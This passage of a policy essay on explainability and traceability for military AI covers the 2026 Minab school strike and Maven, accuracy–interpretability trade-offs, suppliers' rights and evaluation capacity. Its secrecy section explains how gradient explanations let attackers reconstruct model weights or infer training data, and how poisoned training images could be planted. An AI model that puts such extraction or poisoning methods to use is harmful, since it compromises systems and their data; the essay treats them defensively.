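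The claim that explainability provides the missing knowledge is also doubtful, because it treats explanations of outputs and records of development as interchangeable. A heat map that looks convincing but misrepresents how the model reached its output leaves the ministry worse off than before, because it adds confidence without information. A training log can show that a whole class of vehicles is missing from the training data, even though it does not explain the alert. The argument therefore supports traceability better than it supports requiring an explanation for every output.

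### Arguments for relying on validated black boxes

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex London (2019) defends using opaque tools that careful testing has validated. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Theories about mechanisms can also be wrong, so a treatment with a plausible explanation may do worse than one with good trial results. London would rather regulators check a tool's accuracy on a specific task than require someone to explain how it works.

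A ministry that fielded a detector because its explanations made sense would repeat a mistake doctors made in the 1980s. They gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that those irregularities led to sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths.

The comparison with medicine is less favourable to opaque military systems in other respects. A drug trial can usually recruit patients similar to those who will take the drug, whereas an army may not know where it will fight next. A drug's chemistry stays the same, but a software update can change how a military system behaves. Some bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, and doctors respond by monitoring and by changing prescriptions, but an enemy can study a system's test results and adapt deliberately. Medicine also tolerates a lack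 of explanation much more readily than a lack of traceability, since regulators who accept ignorance of a drug's mechanism still insist on knowing its ingredients and how the factory made it.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Scott Robbins (2019) objects to general principles of explicability. He argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on the kind of system that makes it, so a rule covering all AI would burden many harmless uses. The "catch" is that, for decisions that do need explaining, people must already know which considerations are acceptable in order to judge the explanation. If they know that, Robbins argues, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

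This argument works better for decisions about loans than for recognising vehicles. The ministry's engineers know that tracks, a turret and armour plating are acceptable reasons for calling something an armoured vehicle, but nobody can write a reliable program that finds a turret in millions of pixels under dust and shadow. People can also recognise an unacceptable reason without a full list of acceptable ones, as an engineer would on learning that the detector relies on cloud cover. Robbins's first point still stands, though, and it favours requirements that depend on what a system's output can lead to.

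### Explanations for handlers and for engineers

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) most directly challenges explainability requirements for military AI. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals follows clear rules, and its crew needs to predict when it will work rather than explain each of its actions. Opacity may also be harmless in some uses. Wood's example is AI pilots for close-range combat between fighter jets, where they are much less likely to mistake a civilian for a target.

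When a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read its explanations. An explanation given before launch would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition the weapon might meet, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. When a person does oversee the system, they may not have time to read an explanation. Wood also cites computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of two heat maps of the same picture of a dog, which looked much alike even though one showed evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

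Wood worries most that explanations might replace training on each system. Commanders may come to believe that anyone can operate an explainable system, or that training on one system is enough for another. Officials may also treat explainability as a "check box" for permission to deploy. Wood would prefer each system to have a dedicated handler who trains with it, as a soldier does with a combat dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind but can often predict its behaviour better than an animal psychologist could. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same.

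The analogy is good for common behaviour but weak for rare failures. A handler who has watched 500 correct alerts can rule out a failure rate above about 0.6 per cent, which is still far above 1 in 10,000. Retraining could also give the detector new habits overnight, which does not happen to a dog, and the handler would then be relying on familiarity with a version that no longer exists. Unlike a fault in one dog, a fault in the detector appears in every copy the ministry has installed.

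Wood still expects explanations to help designers train systems and troubleshooters find the cause of unwanted behaviour. Designers and troubleshooters produce much of the evidence in a safety case. His argument assumes that developers act in good faith, test extensively and field systems that do not keep learning in service. A ministry has to check those assumptions, and development records are one of the few ways to do it.

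Engineers need more than a failure count to repair a model. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error that come from the learning process. The type of model may be unable to represent the right rule, the training data may be an inadequate sample of the world, or the training run may have stopped at a poor solution. For the school bus, the respective remedies would be a different network, more pictures of buses, or another training run. Test results show only that the detector fails on buses, so an engineer without the record has to guess which remedy to try. The engineer might add pictures of yellow school buses and see the score improve, while the detector still fails on white coaches as often as before.

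Legal reviewers may have to consider every circumstance in which forces could use a weapon, but no test programme includes them all. A reviewer who knows what the training images contained can judge which untested conditions deserve concern, and does not necessarily need an account of the network's internal workings. Approving a detector only for deserts in daylight may be safer than accepting a contractor's explanation of why it should also work in towns.

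### Investigating an accident: the Minab strike

After an accident, investigators need to know what happened that one time rather than how often the system fails in general. A case from 2026 shows how hard that can be to find out.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from 156 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, which runs on Palantir software, combines data from many sources and helps staff identify priority targets and choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

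The first accounts of the strike on an Iranian school mostly blamed people and old data. Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on 11 March attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, drawing on the New York Times, reported that officials considered AI an unlikely cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school. Reviewers who did not compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

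Investigators later found that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and some of the military's systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that by September Pentagon investigators had found that outdated intelligence, stale satellite imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

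Bloomberg reported in October that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings. It began an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers demanded the results on 13 July. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that they were still unreleased. The public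 therefore relies largely on anonymous officials and leaks for information about the causes.

These reports conflict less than they seem to. If an analyst classed the site as military years ago and nobody corrected the entry, Maven could have recommended the site because of that entry while working as designed. Palantir could then truthfully deny a software fault, and critics could still blame the military for relying on a system that did not warn users about old data. But Maven might also have classified the site itself or moved a doubtful entry up the list, and the claim that it recommended the target does not establish which of these happened.

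An explanation of the recommendation might not have saved anyone. If the system had displayed "listed as a military site", that could have been a perfectly faithful account of why it recommended the school. The listing was the problem. A date beside it, with a warning that nobody had compared it with newer images, would have been more useful. More than 120 House Democrats asked in a letter of 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The following records would answer that question and the ones that follow from it:

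| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Who classed the site as military, when, and from which images? | Full history of its entry in the target database |
| Did anyone planning the strike receive the analyst's note? | The note, and logs of who received and opened it |
| Did a model classify the site, rank it or only display it? | Maven's log for the site, with model versions, inputs, scores and any instructions to a language model |
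| What could the people reviewing the target see? | Saved copy of the target file as displayed, including image dates and warnings |
| Who approved the strike, and how long did they take? | Approval log with times |
| Had anyone tested how Maven handles out-of-date entries? | Test reports and any safety case |

Most of these records describe how the system was used, not how it was developed. Investigators would need the training data of Maven's image models only if the logs showed that one of those models had misclassified the school. They would then have the same questions about labels, versions and missing examples as for the school-bus alert. If the logs showed only an outdated database entry, the training data would not help explain the strike.

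*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after forces misidentified them. Crootof attributes these mistakes to a recurring institutional failure that AI may speed up. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

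Checking whether AI played a role in a strike requires records that may not exist. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, asked about a death in the February 2024 American strikes on Iraq and Syria. A military spokesperson replied that they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If Maven's logs for Minab have the same gap, even releasing the Pentagon's inquiry in full may not settle what role AI played there.

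## Trade-offs with performance, secrecy, suppliers' rights and speed

The Minab investigators need logs, but keeping such logs takes storage and staff time, and an enemy who stole them could learn how American forces choose targets. Explainability can also reduce a model's accuracy, expose a supplier's trade secrets and delay a system that soldiers want. The size of these drawbacks depends on whether a ministry asks for a model that people can read, an explanation of each output or a development record.

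### Performance

An interpretable model has to take a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few curves. Write F for all the models a developer could train and G for the interpretable ones among them. Because every model in G is also in F:

lowest possible error in F ≤ lowest possible error in G

The formula allows for a gap but does not give its size. If one of the best models is simple, there is no gap. The developer may also fail to find the best model in F. When data is scarce, a search through many complicated models can pick one that fits chance patterns in the training examples, and a simple model may then do better on new cases.

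Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument is strongest for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or mileage. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again, needs more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. Typing errors are also more likely on long forms. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

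Being able to read a model can help people improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Rudin also criticises a graph from DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose. The graph's axes had no units, and it was not based on an experiment.

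Later studies of tabular data partly support this view. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study that found a limited loss of accuracy across 16 tasks in drug research, and another that found no direct trade-off in public policy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently the best at classification, and those that search for especially small models took much longer to train. The study did not include opaque models, so a ministry can use it to choose between interpretable methods, but not to decide between an interpretable method and an opaque one.

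Opaque models have improved since Rudin wrote. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) rates methods by how often they beat one another, using the Elo system from chess. If two methods are g points apart, the better one should win on this share of datasets:

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a leading interpretable method, makes predictions from a data table by drawing a curve for each column and adding up the values. In mid-2025 it had a rating of 1,292, while the top-ranked method, an opaque neural network, had 1,569. At those ratings, the network would be expected to beat EBM about 83 per cent of the time. By late 2026 the gap between EBM and the top-ranked method had grown to 703 points, or an expected win rate of about 98 per cent, according to a ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The new leaders are tabular foundation models, large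 networks that learn from millions of artificial tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training.

The EBM still does well against older opaque methods. With default settings it scored 1,192, close to the 1,209 of XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Win rates also exaggerate practical differences, because a method can win often by small margins. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over tree-based methods at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar gap, with average scores of 0.854 and 0.828 on 49 datasets.

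Military planners usually have to predict outcomes for later dates and new places, which is harder than predicting more cases like those in the training data. Prior Labs, which develops a foundation model, notes in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that earlier foundation models fell behind well-tuned conventional methods on tests of this harder kind of prediction. The best conventional methods in those tests were also neural networks, so the result does not show that interpretable models do better. A ministry would have to compare the candidate models on its own data, training them on past years and testing them on the latest.

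*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that, for decisions that deeply affect lives, nobody should use an opaque model without proving that no interpretable one is similarly accurate. Nobody can test every possible interpretable model, so a ministry could more realistically require a serious attempt to build one. Some researchers are also combining opaque and interpretable models. One system in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) uses a foundation model to draw the curves of an additive model, so people can still read the result.

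Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts people can name, such as "tracks" or "row of windows", and chooses a label from those scores alone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this restriction often lowers accuracy, but that training the model to imitate an opaque one reduces the loss. In *AnyBottle* (2026), concept bottleneck models matched or beat the opaque models they imitated on four of six datasets and came within two points on the others.

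*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the ministry's problem. Most of the researchers work for the French defence company Thales. They built a model to imitate a detector that finds vehicles, aircraft and boats from above. Using about ten concepts per class, the model gave the same label as the detector 93 per cent of the time on average. It attributed one "vehicle" label mainly to the surrounding road and a "white blurry shape on darker background". But it explains only the label, not how the detector located the object. Telling a bus from an armoured carrier also requires finer distinctions than telling a car from a boat, and a substitute that disagrees with the original on 7 per cent of objects would need its own safety tests.

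Even when a concept has a clear name, its score can carry information that the name does not suggest, and a reader who trusts the name will then misunderstand the model. On another set of overhead pictures, Bénard and colleagues found that a simpler concept model treated street lights and road signs as evidence for "Sea & Lake".

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) finds that language models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. The gap may be closing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which passes its calculations through a layer of named concepts and can trace an output to parts of the input, to concepts and to training data. Its average score was within about 10 per cent of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing.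 In smaller experiments, the penalty from adding the concept layer did not grow with model size. However, Steerling-8B is far smaller than the leading commercial models, so a ministry that chose it over them today would probably lose much more than 10 per cent in performance on difficult tasks.

Development records, by contrast, cost no accuracy, because writing down a reason does not change the weights.

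### Secrecy

Explanations can reveal the model they explain. Suppose a program scores radar contacts with a linear formula:

score = 3 × speed − 2 × distance + 0.5 × size

The gradient measures how fast the score changes with each input, and here it is (3, −2, 0.5) for every contact. A single gradient-based explanation therefore reveals all the weights. Working them out from scores alone would take three well-chosen contacts, or a million for a linear model with a million weights.

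*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to networks with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit contributes nothing until its input passes zero and then contributes in proportion to that input. Such a network is linear within each region of inputs, and its gradient changes only when a unit switches on or off. An attacker looks for two nearby inputs with different gradients and subtracts one gradient from the other. If the first gradient is (1, 0) and the second is (1.5, −2), the difference of (0.5, −2) belongs to the unit that switched, though its sign is still unknown. After finding every unit this way, the attacker works out the signs from a few more outputs. The number of queries grows slightly faster than the number of hidden units and does not depend on the number of inputs.

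Attackers also needed far fewer queries with gradients in experiments on larger networks. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of such attacks, cites a handwriting network that attackers could copy to 95 per cent accuracy with 10 gradients or 1,000 labels. Copying a harder image classifier took 2.5 million queries with gradients and 20 million without. A supplier would probably notice either number of queries.

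Explanations can also expose training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) used the variance of an explanation across features to infer whether an example was in the training set. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from its training examples, and explanations vary more near the boundary, so a low variance suggests that the example was used in training. The leak was much worse when the explanation consisted of influential training examples. On datasets with many features, the researchers could recover almost the whole training set by requesting explanations for carefully chosen inputs. If the ministry's display answered each alert with the five most influential training pictures, anyone who could use it would see photographs of military exercises.

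A heat map can even reveal the image it explains. Oksuz and colleagues report that attackers reconstructed private images more accurately with heat maps and the model's outputs than with the outputs alone. An officer who sends an ally the heat map but withholds the classified image may therefore disclose part of that image.

The review finds that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. In one study, limiting the detail in explanations and adding noise reduced leaks about training data by 46.5 to 95 per cent, with little loss of usefulness. In another, altering explanations hardly affected attempts to copy the model. Switching explanations off does not stop an attacker who can build them from the model's outputs.

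Leaks through explanations matter most when outsiders can query a system but cannot copy it, as when an ally or a contractor uses a shared service. An enemy usually cannot query a detector on a military network. If the enemy captures a drone and extracts the weights, it can calculate its own heat maps, so the ministry gives away nothing more by having used them.

Published development records would help an enemy more directly. If the ministry disclosed that 39,000 of its training images showed deserts, an enemy could move its tanks into forests. If a published test report had no night-time results, the enemy could move them after dark. A saboteur who knew the name of the image archive could plant poisoned pictures there, and an enemy who knew the name of an open-weight base model could download it and test camouflage against it.

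Keeping these facts secret delays an enemy, but the enemy may still discover the same weaknesses by watching which of its tanks survive. Secrecy can also keep the ministry's own operators from learning that nobody tested the detector at night.

The conflict is partly avoidable because the American principles require understanding by "relevant personnel", not by the public. The ministry could let a few reviewers with security clearances see the images, logs and test failures, and give operators only the resulting limits, such as "not tested in towns or at night". It would have to restrict access to stored explanations and log who opened them, as with other secret files. The public loses most, since it has to trust reviewers whose findings it may never see. Publishing the number of systems reviewed and the number rejected would allow some outside scrutiny without helping an enemy much.

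### Suppliers' rights

A ministry that rents a commercial frontier model, one of the most capable available, usually buys the right to send it questions. The supplier keeps the weights and training data. It may consider its choice of data a trade secret, have licences that forbid sharing it, or fear lawsuits over text it used without permission. Rudin adds that a company charging for each prediction could lose its income if customers learned that a few simple rules work as well.

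The US defence department's purchasing rules have long tied its rights in specially developed software and technical data to who paid for the development. The government usually gets unlimited rights if it paid for everything. If both sides paid, it can normally use the material for government purposes for five years, after which its rights become unlimited. If the supplier paid, the government's rights are much narrower. For commercial software, the government generally accepts the same licence as other customers. Officials devised these categories for material such as engineering drawings and source code, and a supplier could dispute which category covers weights, labels or deleted images.

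The ministry may also have the right to use a file without having the file. If it paid for the whole detector but its contract required delivery only of the finished program, the training log would stay with the contractor. A standard American clause gives the government up to three years after final acceptance to order data and software produced under the contract. An investigator looking into the school-bus alert a year later could still use such a clause to get the log, provided the contractor had kept it. The clause would not cover the base model's training data, because the original developer produced that before the contract existed.

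Public disclosure does not supply the missing information. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by academic researchers, scored large AI developers out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI, whose Grok model the Pentagon has adopted, scored 14. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM does not compete at the frontier as the lowest scorers try to.

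In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate". The government's leverage comes from large contracts and from using several rival suppliers. Under the memorandum, the government uses that leverage mainly to stop suppliers from disabling or changing systems, but officials could also use it to obtain records.

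The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that buyers' leverage over suppliers has limits. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring its model from use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Horowitz questions how the country benefits from losing a leading developer. If a ministry insists on seeing all the training data, the best suppliers could likewise decline to bid.

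Confidential review lets a customer check a supplier's work without taking possession of it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

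Defence ministries could adapt the idea by sending cleared reviewers into a supplier's offices with a fixed list of questions. The reviewers might report, without naming any source, that the supplier can account for 90 per cent of the training text and has no record of checking the rest for sabotage. Such a review depends on the supplier's cooperation. Both companies agreed to the scope of their evaluators' work, and a ministry would need contract terms to get answers about data sources. Those terms should also give the ministry the right to choose the reviewers and see the unredacted findings.

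The ministry can avoid part of the problem by owning more of the system. CSIS wants the armed forces to own the software that coordinates drones and assigns targets, while private companies develop it. The government would then own the logs of recommendations and approvals, even if a rented model produced some of the recommendations. Those logs would help investigators in a case like Minab, but would not show how the supplier trained the model.

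### Speed and cost

People who favour faster fielding point out that delay also leads to deaths. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia uses increasingly autonomous drones in Ukraine and learns from every engagement. CSIS recommends that American forces experiment now, on their own training ranges, and analyse the results after each exercise. It acknowledges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, so the Russian lead is partial.

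Some critics of the current policy agree that the old one was too slow. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the Pentagon's removal of barriers was long overdue. They object that the department did not expand its capacity to evaluate models as quickly. It now wants the newest models within 30 days of release. On 1 May 2026 it increased the number of frontier suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, equipment or legal capacity.

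Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushing can defeat its own purpose, because if nobody has found out where a model fails, operators discover the failures themselves and stop using it. The department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, although Kane and Chaudhry do not show that poor evaluation caused the delay.

In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the order to rewrite the autonomous weapons directive in 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might then close their bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy might provoke such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

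Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven and later the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has supported military AI for years. In February 2026, the Associated Press reported his view that large language models were not ready for national security work, least of all for fully autonomous weapons. Developers have released stronger models since then, and only tests on the intended task can show whether his judgement still holds.

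Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 assumes agencies can pursue speed and safety in parallel. This is realistic for some of the work, such as having engineers write down their reasons as they go. If each engineer spends 15 minutes of an eight-hour day on this, it takes about 3 per cent of their time. Testing can't all be done in parallel, because nobody can fully test a model before it exists.

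Suppose eight suppliers each release four models a year, and a basic evaluation takes one person six weeks. The 32 evaluations would take 192 weeks of staff time, or about four people working for a year. If a thorough evaluation takes 40 weeks of staff time, the same schedule needs about 28 people, and finishing each evaluation within 30 days requires a team of about ten. A ministry without enough staff has to test fewer models, test them less thoroughly or accept delays.

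Storage is a manageable problem. Video at 4 megabits a second takes up 1.8 gigabytes an hour, so a ten-hour flight fits easily on a memory card. Saving every intermediate value in the network would be impractical, because at 50 megabytes a frame and 30 frames a second, it would take 5.4 terabytes an hour. But if the drone saves the original frames, the settings and the model's version, engineers can recalculate those values later, allowing for small differences between processors.

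A small weapon that destroys itself on impact also destroys its memory card. Before it strikes, it could send a short record by radio with the version, time, position, score and a reduced picture, but enemy jamming may block the message, and the transmission may reveal the weapon's position. The ministry might therefore require complete logs on training flights and accept gaps in combat.

Each update creates more checking work, which the ministry can reduce by running the old and new versions on the same recorded flights. If their outputs differ for 300 of 30,000 vehicles, people need to check only those 300 to find where the update made the detector better or worse. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both versions share. If both mark the school bus as armoured, it will not be among the 300, so testers still need a separate set of known hard cases.

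### What to ask of three systems

A ministry with limited money and bargaining power should use them where mistakes do the most harm and people have the least chance to correct them. Its demands might differ, for example, between three hypothetical systems: a logistics planner that predicts which spare parts each base will need, a decision aid that ranks possible targets for officers to review, and an autonomous weapon that selects and attacks vehicles without further approval.

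| Demand | Logistics planner | Decision aid for targeting | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Interpretable, unless an opaque one does clearly better on later data | Opaque models for images and text; readable rules for the final ranking | Opaque model for recognising vehicles; hand-written limits on place, time and type of target |
| Development record | Data sources, version and test results | Full record of fine-tuning; identity of the base model | Full record from pre-training onwards, with reasons for the main choices |
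| Access to the supplier's files | Ordinary commercial licence | Cleared reviewers inspect them at the supplier's offices | Ministry holds the weights, data and logs |
| Explanation for users | Main factors behind each forecast | Source and date of each fact, with warnings about untested conditions | Limits and known failures, taught before launch |
| Logs in use | Forecasts and corrections | Everything the officer saw, with model versions and approvals | Complete in training; short radio record in combat where possible |
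| Updates | Install, then check a sample | Compare versions and retest affected parts first | Retest and approve again before any use |

The planner uses tabular data, so an interpretable model may lose only a few points of accuracy. Supply officers can also correct its mistakes, such as a forecast of demand for snow tyres in the desert. But the ministry should ask for more explainability if the same planner starts to allocate blood supplies, because a bad forecast could then kill someone.

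For the decision aid, the ministry may have to rent a frontier model and accept never seeing most of the training data. It can still require the software around the model to show where each fact came from and how old it is, which matters in cases like Minab. The ministry should also refuse automatic updates, since a supplier could otherwise change how the system ranks targets during a campaign.

The demands on the autonomous weapon would rule out many convenient components, including an open-weight base model with unknown pre-training data. A ministry could afford to have a contractor pre-train a vehicle detector on images the ministry has the right to inspect, because a detector with 200 million weights is tiny beside a frontier language model. If that detector performed worse than one built on the open-weight model, the ministry could narrow the weapon's permitted area and targets until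 tests supported its use, or keep a person in charge of each attack.
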